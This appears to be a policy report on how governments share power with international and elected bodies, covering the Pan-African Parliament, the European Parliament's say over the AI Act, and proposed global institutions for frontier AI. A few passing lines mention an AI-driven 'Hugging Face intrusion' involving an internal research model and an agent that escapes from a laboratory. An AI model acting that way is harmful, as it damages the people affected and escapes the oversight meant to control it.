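These results suggest that a large, specialised body is more likely to get majority voting than a general world authority, and that a dominant member such as the United States will be wary of a strong secretariat. They do not directly explain how states treat elected assemblies, because the delegation score measures the powers of secretariats. The data come from a single year, so they cannot show whether broad tasks caused governments to keep their vetoes. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) later provided yearly scores for 76 organisations, going as far back as 1950, so researchers can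 follow changes within each organisation.

### The Pan-African Parliament's protocol

The Pan-African Parliament, an advisory assembly of the African Union, opened in 2004. In 2014 the Union's leaders adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would make it the Union's "legislative organ" (African Union, 2014) but give it much less power than that phrase suggests. The parliament could draft model laws, which are templates for national legislation, but the heads of state would choose the subjects and would have to approve the drafts. Every country would have five seats, whatever its population. National parliaments would choose the members until the Union agreed on rules for direct elections.

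The protocol needs 28 ratifications, just over half of the Union's 55 members. In a resolution, the Pan-African Parliament (2014) aimed to reach that number by 2016. In June 2022, Morocco became the 14th country to ratify it (African Union, *The Kingdom of Morocco ratifies Pan-African Parliament Protocol*, 2022). The Central African Republic was the 15th (Pan-African Parliament, *Central African Republic ratifies the Malabo Protocol*). The total was still 15 in May 2026 (Heller, *Reimagining PAP From Symbolic to Effective Governance*, 2026). That is one ratification in almost four years, and at that pace the remaining 13 would take about 50 more years.

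Fortune Charumbira, then the parliament's president, made a similar estimate in Nation's *Kenya pledges to ratify Malabo protocol in push to fortify Pan-African Parliament*, and added that the protocol might never get enough support. Kenya's pledge shows how a government can endorse an assembly without empowering it. Kenya signed the protocol in July 2023, but the legal database AfricanLII's treaty list shows no ratification.

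By contrast, 49 states ratified the earlier protocol that set up the parliament as an advisory body, according to Mail & Guardian's *PAP, Traoré and the farce of Pan-Africanism without power* (2026). The difference is surprising because the new powers are modest. Population cannot explain it, since every country would have the same number of seats. Fear of being outvoted on binding laws cannot explain it either, since the parliament could not pass any. Heller argues that many governments do not want to give up even limited authority or face the parliament's scrutiny. This fits the explanations based on control and on an assembly's ambitions.

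But 40 missing ratifications do not mean that 40 governments object. Governments are often slow to ratify African Union treaties, as they were with the cybersecurity convention. Heller also mentions the parliament's audit irregularities and leadership disputes, which may have put governments off. The protocol requires national legislators who join the parliament to resign their seats at home, so the legislators who have to approve the protocol might be voting against their own interests.

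Some governments may see little need for the protocol because the parliament is already drafting the kind of text the protocol would authorise. In August 2026 the parliament launched model laws on gender equality, labour migration and soil management (MyJoyOnline, *Pan-African Parliament launches 3 model laws to advance continental legislative harmonisation*, 2026). It has since presented a wider programme of reforms to the head of the African Union's Commission (Ndong, *UA : Le Parlement panafricain engage un vaste chantier de réformes institutionnelles*, 2026).

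### Public support for elected global institutions

If voters reject the idea of an elected global body, governments that refuse to create one are only reflecting public opinion. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested this by surveying 42,469 people in 17 countries that contain 54% of the world's population. The surveys took place between 2017 and 2021, and the total includes 501 people in an American pilot. Each person read one randomly assigned description of a world government and rated it on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

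| World government described as | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

In the description "limited to global issues", national governments would keep control of everything else. Support was generally higher in more populous, poorer, less free and less powerful countries. Support for the version that was both democratic and limited averaged 64% in free countries and 74% in the others. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. That result is less precise than the international totals because nearly a third of the Americans gave no answer, leaving only about 180 answers for each version.

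Most respondents outside the United States evidently do not reject democratic government above the state in principle. But the "democratic" version included "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation", so a supporter might have had citizens' assemblies in mind instead of a parliament. Respondents were also not told how many seats each country would have, or asked to imagine losing an important vote. Support could fall considerably once people saw the seat shares.

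An earlier experiment came closer to that test. Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera (2022) asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between designs for the UN. They found widespread support for bodies that would represent citizens more directly. But respondents' preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence, as the population explanation predicts.

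Voters may approve of a reform without caring enough to demand it, and a government can safely ignore such a reform. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports a survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, most of whom did not see major deficiencies in how democratic global governance is.

Research on international redistribution also shows that politicians are more cautious than voters. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes surveys in the United States and four western European countries about a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. Six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included the scheme, and a test for insincere answers found no sign of exaggeration. Yet policymakers rarely propose such schemes. Public hostility therefore does little to explain their reluctance in most of the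 countries surveyed, though it may be an obstacle in the United States.

### How the European Parliament gained its powers

All four explanations would have predicted a weak European Parliament, and for decades it was weak. Berthold Rittberger's *Building Europe's Parliament* (2005) gives the best-known account of why governments strengthened it anyway. In this account, governments pool or delegate powers because they expect to gain from cooperation, but their national parliaments then lose control over some decisions. Politicians who believe elected representatives should control those who govern see this loss as a gap in democratic legitimacy. They disagree about how to fill it, partly because they have different ideas of democracy at home, but one solution is to give a European assembly some of the control that national parliaments have lost.

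Three episodes fit this account well. In 1951 six countries created the European Coal and Steel Community, with an independent High Authority to run the common market in those goods. They added an assembly of 78 members, whom national parliaments could appoint from their own ranks. The assembly could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote but could not make laws. France, West Germany and Italy had 18 seats each, regardless of population.

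In 1970 the Community began to receive its own revenue, including customs duties, and national parliaments no longer voted on this money each year. In return, governments gave the European Parliament a say over part of the budget. The Single European Act of 1986 then extended majority voting among ministers to most laws on the single market. A national parliament could no longer stop such a law by telling its minister to veto it. The same treaty gave the European Parliament a stronger role in amending legislation.

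The Treaty of Rome provided for direct elections to the European Parliament in 1957, but governments agreed to hold them only in 1974. At the same summit they created the European Council, which also strengthened their own collective position. The Maastricht Treaty later gave the Parliament the power to block some laws, and in 2009 the Lisbon Treaty made its consent necessary for most laws, which is why it could co-write the AI Act.

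Rittberger's account explains why governments were willing to act in 1970 and 1986, when the Parliament had little power to force them. It works less well for the Amsterdam Treaty, because the Parliament's tactics had already made the old rule hard to use. The two accounts are compatible, since governments can create an assembly to make up for a loss of democratic control, and that assembly can later bargain for more power.

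When member governments shared their lawmaking power with the elected Parliament, they also kept important safeguards. Ministers in the Council must still approve legislation, and the Parliament usually cannot propose laws. It normally has only a consultative role on taxes and little formal power over foreign and defence policy.

### Could a global assembly meet the same conditions?

| Condition that helped in Europe | Could a global body meet it? |
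|---|---|
| Governments had already given up some vetoes | Hardly at present, except in specialised organisations |
| All the members were democracies | Not if China takes part |
| The seat formula protected small states without costing a dominant state its influence | Difficult, because of the gap between American power and population |
| The assembly's powers grew in small steps | Yes |
| Governments remained joint lawmakers | Yes |

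A global assembly could copy the slow growth of powers and the continuing role for governments. It could also start with members from national parliaments, as campaigners for a UN Parliamentary Assembly suggest, so states would not have to agree on worldwide elections at the outset.

The lack of binding global decisions is a bigger obstacle. Rittberger argues that assemblies gain powers after governments hand over decisions that national parliaments used to control. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI makes no binding decisions, so an assembly attached to it would have nothing to control. If a future international body could set binding rules for AI developers by majority vote, legislators in many countries might demand a share in its decisions. But the US Senate would first have to approve a treaty creating such a body by a two-thirds majority, and it could refuse to give up control.

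China's political system raises a different problem. European politicians who had lost parliamentary control at home had reason to want it restored at a higher level. The Chinese government has no comparable tradition of answering to an elected opposition, and competitive elections to a world assembly could embarrass it. Hooghe and Marks found that democracy made no measurable difference, but they measured secretariats and votes among governments, so their finding offers little reassurance about an elected assembly.

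A group of democracies could meet more of the conditions if it did not include the United States, whose size would upset the balance of seats. Such a group could pool some decisions about AI first and give an assembly more control over them later. But its only leverage over American and Chinese developers would be control over access to its members' markets.

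## How much say does the European Parliament have over frontier AI?

The European Parliament is the only elected body above the national level that has helped write binding law on frontier AI. Its members had as much say as national governments over the text of the AI Act. They have much less say over how the Commission applies it, partly because the EU treaties leave most such decisions to the Commission and committees of national officials.

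### An equal share in writing the law

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Parliament added some to its version, adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Together they have almost half the EU's population, and with one more government they could have blocked the law in the Council. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the December 2023 deal included them, with the strictest for models trained using more than 10^25 operations. The Commission and other governments also wanted binding duties, so the outcome was not due to Parliament alone.

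Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators (co-rapporteurs). In The European Files, he credits Parliament's amendments with adding respect for human rights to the Act's first article.

Parliament moved faster in 2026. In March, more than 50 members got the Commission to admit that the AI Act did not ban apps that make fake nude images of real people, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). Governments had just voted for such a ban, and leading members of Parliament backed one a week later (CNA's *EU lawmakers support ban on AI apps generating explicit images*). On 26 March the full Parliament voted 569 to 45 to include the ban in its position on the amending law (Mediafax's *Aplicațiile de tip nudifier, interzise. Parlamentul European, decizie privind Inteligența Artificială*).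 On 16 June it approved the text agreed with the Council by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December.

Members could add the ban only because the Commission had already proposed to amend the Act. Parliament can ask for a new law if a majority of all its members agree, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

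### Delegated and implementing acts

The EU has two ways of filling in details that a law leaves open. In a delegated act, the Commission amends or supplements less essential parts of the law, and either Parliament or the Council can block the result. In an implementing act, the Commission sets uniform conditions for carrying out the law, under the control of a committee of national officials.

The 10^25 threshold falls under the first method. Suppose the Commission raised it to 10^26, which would free some developers from the strictest duties. Parliament would have three months to object and could extend that period by another three. It would need 361 votes to block the change, a majority of all its 720 members. In the June vote on the amending law, 654 members took part. With the same turnout, the new threshold would take effect even if 350 members voted against it and 304 for it.

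The social democrats, liberals, Greens and Left together hold about 310 seats, so they would need around 50 more votes from members further to the right. Parliament also could not replace 10^26 with a compromise figure, or make the Commission lower the threshold if smaller models became dangerous. It could revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but the existing figure would remain.

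The Commission uses implementing acts to set the procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines. A committee of member-state governments votes on each draft. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it, unless an appeal committee of the same governments decides otherwise. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, but not if more than half of the member states object. Parliament sees the drafts and can declare that one goes beyond what the law allows. The Commission must then review that draft but can leave it unchanged.

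| Decision under the AI Act | Form | Member governments | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a new practice | Amending law | Must agree | Must agree |
| Changing the compute threshold, or the criteria for designating models below it | Delegated act | Can block | Can block with 361 votes |
| Adding a high-risk use | Delegated act | Can block | Can block with 361 votes |
| Procedures for evaluations and fines | Implementing act | Can block in committee | Can object, without binding effect |
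| Making a code of practice generally valid across the EU | Implementing act | Can block in committee | Can object, without binding effect |
| Fining a particular developer | Commission decision | No vote | No vote |

Parliament therefore has more say over which models face the strictest duties than over how the AI Office investigates them. It accepted this arrangement when it approved the Act, but it had little choice, because the treaties reserve control over implementing acts for the member states.

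### Questions, money and censure

Members can still put pressure on the Commission after a law has passed. Parliament has a working group on the AI Act, which first met with the AI Office in October 2024 (Bertuzzi, 2024, *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*). Committees can also question officials in public. In September 2025 a Commission official told the civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" on the Act was "not on the table" (Biometric Update). Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The official's answer was accurate, since the proposal was less than an overall moratorium, but it gave members little warning of the proposal.

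Members have also tried to influence the code of practice that tells developers how they can comply. In March 2025, Benifei and other negotiators of the Act, including the Spanish government's representative, urged Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to reject any code that did not protect society against systemic risks (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Benifei and Michael McNamara, the working group's co-chairs, later endorsed the finished code (MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice*). The Act gave members no vote on it, and it is hard to tell how much the letter changed.

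Parliament has power over money because it adopts the EU's yearly budget together with the Council. A Commission official put the AI Office's staff at 145 in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission wanted another 38 posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. Members can support such a request, but cutting the budget is a poor way to punish weak enforcement because it would leave fewer people to enforce the Act.

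A quarter of Parliament's members can request a committee of inquiry into whether the Commission or national governments have broken EU law or applied it badly. Such a committee can invite OpenAI's executives but cannot force them to testify, whereas the US Congress can subpoena them. Parliament can also sue the Commission in the Court of Justice if it believes an implementing act goes beyond what the AI Act allows.

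Parliament's most drastic power is a vote of censure, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. A successful vote removes the entire Commission, so members cannot use it to dismiss only the commissioner responsible for AI. No censure motion has ever passed. One against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission in July 2025 failed by 360 votes to 175.

### Disputes over enforcement and liability

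*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission says OpenAI had briefed Commission officials beforehand, so the news may simply not have reached members of Parliament. Developers send incident reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, and members depend on those bodies to pass them on.

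In late November, 81 members from the Green, Left, liberal and social democratic groups wrote to the Commission and the member states, asking that authorities look for violations of the ban on fake nude images instead of waiting for complaints, according to Heute's *Nacktbild-Apps verboten*. They were also concerned that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority to enforce the ban. Politico had counted six such countries earlier that month, so either three had since acted or the two counts used different criteria. An earlier letter on the same subject had 119 signatures, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Undress' Apps Used to Target Austrian MEP and Dozens of Women*.

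Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, told The Brussels Times that her country had divided the work by sector, which required more legal preparation because it had to formally appoint several authorities. She had supported the ban and set money aside for the main regulator. Members of the European Parliament considered the task urgent, but the Belgian parliament still had to pass the necessary law and had not set a date for the vote.

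Parliament cannot appoint a Belgian regulator or fine Belgium for not having one. Only the Commission or another member state can take a government to court over such a breach, and the Court of Justice has long held that the Commission may choose whether to do so.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Parliament wanted to negotiate the law but could not stop the Commission from withdrawing it in 2025. In a plenary debate on 22 October 2026, social democrats and Greens demanded its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers development and testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Such a law could help the victims of an agent that escapes from a laboratory, where the AI Act's product rules are hardest to apply. Benifei has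 also pointed out that a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which do not yet apply. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, blamed the directive's withdrawal on "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). His statement is evidence that governments resisted the proposal, but the Commission was also trying to simplify EU law, which gave it its own reason to drop the proposal. Parliament was also divided, so the directive might have failed even if the Council had been willing.

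Members agreed more readily on international action. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems go on the market. The EU would need Parliament's consent to join a treaty setting up such a system, as it does for any agreement on subjects where Parliament shares lawmaking power. In 2012 Parliament used this power to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the EU and most of its member states had already signed.

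### The AI Office that Parliament proposed

In its June 2023 position, Parliament called for an AI Office outside the Commission to coordinate national authorities, monitor large training runs and hold regular talks with model developers. The Council's December 2022 position relied instead on a board of member states' representatives. The two sides later agreed on an office inside the Commission.

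| | Parliament's 2023 proposal | The office inside the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent EU body | Part of the Commission |
| Who directs it | A board on which each national supervisory authority has one vote | The Commission |
| Enforcement against model developers | Mainly national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Accountability to Parliament | Direct | Through the Commission |

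Parliament's proposal would have given national regulators more influence over the AI Office than they have now, because the Commission and three other EU bodies would have sat on its board without a vote. Parliament did not ask to run the office itself. In the final deal, Parliament gave up an independent office that would have answered directly to it and got a supervisor with much stronger powers over developers.

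### Why the office went to the Commission

Member states agreed to give the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models and extended its reach in July 2026. If they had wanted above all to keep power for themselves, Parliament's version should have suited them better. Resistance from governments explains some limits on the AI Office, such as its exclusion from certain police and border systems, but not why the office is inside the Commission.

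EU case law gave lawmakers a reason to avoid an independent agency. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had delegated the scheme to two private-law bodies. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that remain open to review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. Lawyers have since applied this "Meroni doctrine" to EU agencies. The doctrine could create legal problems for an agency that had to decide whether a model's systemic risk was acceptable, because the AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

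But the doctrine allows strong agencies. In 2014 the Court upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the authority's decisions. The authority also supervises credit rating agencies directly and has fined them. Lawmakers could therefore have let an AI agency demand documents and fine developers, and left the most open-ended decisions to the Commission. The office Parliament proposed would have faced even less difficulty under the doctrine, because it had few binding powers.

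Speed is a better explanation for putting the AI Office inside the Commission rather than creating a new agency. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act. A new agency needs a law, a host city, a director and its own administration. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, for example, was proposed in 2021, received its legal basis in 2024 and will not supervise firms directly until 2028. On a similar timetable, there would have been no central supervisor for years after the first duties on model developers applied in August 2025. But speed does not explain why lawmakers kept the arrangement when they amended the Act in 2026, unless they feared that a move would disrupt enforcement just as it began.

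### Do member states keep power from Parliament?

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. National governments control the committees that vote on enforcement procedures, and Parliament has no equivalent. Governments also wrote the treaties, which deny Parliament a general right to propose laws and the power to dismiss an individual commissioner. Legislatures seldom enforce laws themselves, but the European Parliament is weak even by their standards, since many national parliaments can propose laws freely and force witnesses to appear.

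The claim fits poorly with how the AI Act was written. National governments accepted the elected European Parliament as an equal partner, and three of the most powerful governments could not stop it from securing binding duties on frontier developers.

Some of Parliament's weakness also comes from its own divisions. The 81 members who signed the November letter are about a ninth of Parliament. Members who want stricter rules need a majority to use Parliament's strongest powers, and they do not clearly have one on liability.

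Governments have accepted more parliamentary control over other supervisors. Parliament must approve the chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, and it has a similar veto over the chair of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority. It has no vote on the head of the AI Office, who is a Commission official. The AI Act does not show whether governments would have refused such a vote or whether Parliament lost the chance to get one when lawmakers chose the quicker solution.

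## How could global powers over frontier AI be designed so that states accept them?

Proposals for global AI institutions differ most in what they would require of the countries that host frontier developers. A country with no such developer would give up little by accepting inspections of frontier laboratories, while the United States and China would give up a great deal. The five designs in the table range from a body that grades national regulators to one that would own the most capable models.

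| Design | Powers that move up | Who decides, and how | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of regulators | Setting minimum standards; judging whether countries meet them | A board of frontier states, other states and experts; voting rule left open | Inspections, fines and orders; military AI |
| Inspection agency | Inspecting sites; reporting breaches | A board of governments, mostly by simple majority | Fines and orders |
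| Catastrophe-only organisation | Registering high-risk models; responding to emergencies | States, companies, researchers and civil society; states can veto founding standards | All other AI policy |
| Joint development | Approving large training runs; building and releasing the most capable models | Governments, with votes weighted by investment | Rules for smaller models and for most uses |
| Elected or federal body | Scrutiny at first; later whatever its charter lists | Legislators or elected delegates, usually by majority | Everything the charter does not list |

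### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for frontier AI and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. In the paper's example, a certified country would license companies that train large models, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the training and release of models that take more than 10^24 operations to train (a tenth of the EU's threshold). Developers would have to apply before training began, so the standards would cover models that a company never sells, which the EU's product rules barely cover.

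Member countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. The organisation could also require countries to adopt these bans to be certified. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

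Parts of this design already work in other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments. The US aviation regulator runs its own checks and can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution, however, that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

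The United States could accept this more easily than foreign inspections, because American officials would still oversee American laboratories and keep the laboratories' secrets from international staff. A country without qualified inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues mention weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved, but they do not choose a voting rule.

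The trade threat is weakest against the United States, the country that matters most. If the EU, Japan and India certified one another and the United States refused to take part, the other three would have to ban every American car, medicine or program that American AI had helped to design. That might soon mean almost all of them, so Washington would doubt that the three would carry out the threat.

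A ban on the uncertified models themselves would be more believable. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest something similar. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to developers that accept independent audits and mandatory testing before release. The countries could even make access depend on how a company runs its internal tests. But if the company refused, businesses in those countries would lose a leading model while competitors elsewhere kept it.

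### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

The IAEA checks countries' nuclear material against their own records. Its board has 35 member governments, with places reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

An AI agency could check chips and training records in a similar way. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. His objection applies more to small models that anyone can copy than to the largest training runs,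 which need data centers that inspectors can find.

The nuclear bargain is a poor model for governing AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return get help with civilian nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. Under an equivalent AI treaty, countries such as Kenya would have to accept inspections, while the United States and China could decide what inspectors saw. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the leading AI powers are competing with each other.

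Rivals have nonetheless accepted each other's inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The American plant, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules. Inspectors checked what left the site but learned little about how the missiles worked.

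To judge whether a training run is safe, an AI inspector might have to examine it closely enough to learn methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The United States would be more likely to accept an agency that only counted chips and confirmed how much computation a company had used. Such an agency could detect a secret training run, but it could not tell whether a declared one was safe. If it found a violation by an American or Chinese company, referring the case to the UN Security Council would achieve little, because both countries have a veto.

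### A narrow mandate against catastrophe

Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, tries to win broad membership by leaving out most of what governments disagree about. Her organisation, IAIGO, would deal only with catastrophic risks and not with privacy, bias or market regulation. The EU would launch it. (Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, uses the same acronym for a UN treaty body with a wider mandate.)

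IAIGO would work through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send requests to a model on a developer's computers. Developers would register the APIs of high-risk models, possibly under a new internet domain, .aiapi. A company that broke the rules could lose its registration, its access keys or its reputation. A rapid-response body could meet within hours of a warning.

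States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. Governments could veto founding standards but not technical enforcement, so no government could use a veto to protect its own company when IAIGO found a violation. But if the four groups had equal votes, the other three could outvote all governments on enforcement, and states may object even more to being outvoted by foreign companies than by foreign governments.

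A reluctant government might still join because it would keep control of nearly all AI policy, and Bayer thinks the scheme could start without a treaty that parliaments must ratify. The registry would also build on contracts that developers already use to restrict their customers.

However, removing a model from a registry does not switch it off. A company could serve customers through an unregistered address, as Bayer acknowledges, or use the model only on its own computers. The research model behind much of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal, so IAIGO would have had no customer access to withdraw. A registry would be more useful for cutting off a criminal who rents a model from a cooperative developer.

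### Joint development with weighted votes

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that governments build the most capable models together and that frontier training outside the project stop. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. It presents the details of the proposal as guesses.

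One model for such powers is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's votes depended on how much it expected to use the system. The founders' shares shrank in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17% of the total.

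| | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers held the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 50.6% |
| Western Europe | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17% |

The second column multiplies each founder's share by 0.83. For the American starting share, the table uses the 61% in the 1964 agreement instead of Forethought's figure of 60.1%, which would have fallen to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also reports.

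The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could block any decision. But to pass 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other countries. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over satellites, the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply exactly enough votes, so Western Europe could only delay the decision.

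Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone could predict the result of a vote. The United States had also promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its votes at 40%, however much it used the system. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for control in the early years, when Intelsat chose which type of satellite to build.

The AGI project would give the United States 52% of the votes. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have 15% between them. Investors who joined later could buy 23%, and the last 10% would be for countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so the United States would need at least five of the other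 eight founders to agree.

The second condition, the founders' test, is essential because companies could buy shares but not vote. If 22% of all shares carried no vote and did not count toward the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds. Without the founders' test, it could then take every major decision without an ally. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out that test and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

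The proposal also gives the allies physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership could shut the centers down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founders.

The United States might agree because it would lead a monopoly, share the cost and secure essential supplies such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Its allies might agree because the alternative could be an American project in which they had no vote.

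The design's greatest weakness is how China might react. Forethought would invite China to join later, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But China could still see an American-led monopoly on AGI as a threat, and the project might then speed up the race it is meant to slow. American developers would also have to become contractors to the project or give up frontier training. And the allies' safeguards would fail if the United States secretly kept a usable copy of the weights.

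### An assembly or a constitution

Campaigners have sought a UN Parliamentary Assembly for decades. *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*, an encyclopedia article, reports that by December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed the current campaign, which began in 2007. The UN General Assembly could create an advisory assembly under Article 22 of the UN Charter, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Giving it binding powers would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

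The World Federalist Movement, which wants stronger democratic institutions above the state, endorsed the assembly and a conference to review the Charter at its November 2025 congress, according to Democracy Without Borders' *World federalists champion broad agenda for global change*. But in a submission to the UN on AI, it asked for a framework convention prepared by a world conference and did not mention an assembly. Anyone who wants an elected body with a role in AI would have to combine the two proposals.

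A modest design would let the assembly question the heads of international AI bodies, hear from people harmed by AI and publish reports. States would lose no legal powers, and countries without a frontier developer would gain a public platform. The assembly might later vote on standards those bodies propose, but it would then face the disputes over seats and control that have kept other assemblies weak.

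Guerreschi and Savio (2024) would begin with a constitution, and they propose a worldwide counterpart to the Annapolis Convention to bring it about. At that convention in 1786, delegates from five American states called for the larger one that wrote the US Constitution the next year. Under the proposal, as few as seven diverse countries would start the process, attract dozens more and then hold a constituent assembly. Its charter would take effect once 65% of the participating states had ratified it (26 out of 40, for example). The United States and China could join at any stage, perhaps with somewhat more voting power than the others. The new organisation would also set up a public-private consortium to build safe, highly capable AI.

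The American example shows how a few states can start a union that others later find hard to stay out of. Rhode Island boycotted the convention and at first refused to ratify. It ratified narrowly in May 1790, days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. But Rhode Island was the smallest state, and the holdouts from a charter on AI would probably include the two largest powers. Guerreschi and Savio reply that the participants would still gain bargaining power over trade and safety rules. That is plausible if they include large markets. However, a consortium without American or Chinese developers would struggle to build a competitive model.

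### Devices that limit a transfer

Most of these designs would need further limits before a cautious government signed. Governments have used several devices of this kind elsewhere.

The most familiar approach is to enumerate powers, so that the founding treaty lists what the global body may do and states keep the rest. This has had mixed results, because a broadly worded power can expand. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm. A power over "safety of frontier AI" could expand in the same way once schools, hospitals and armies use the same models. A treaty could reduce this risk by naming forbidden subjects, such as political speech and taxation, and by letting members challenge the body in court.

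An expiry date lets governments try an arrangement without accepting it permanently. The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002 after 50 years, as planned. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. For the AGI project, Forethought suggests an interim treaty, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That may be too late, because the United States would have less reason to offer concessions if AGI had made it far stronger. Intelsat's other members, by contrast, could expect to catch up with American technology before they renegotiated. An earlier review, tied to a date or to the amount of training compute, would protect the allies better. *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI"*, from Guerreschi's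 website, instead suggests regular constitutional conventions.

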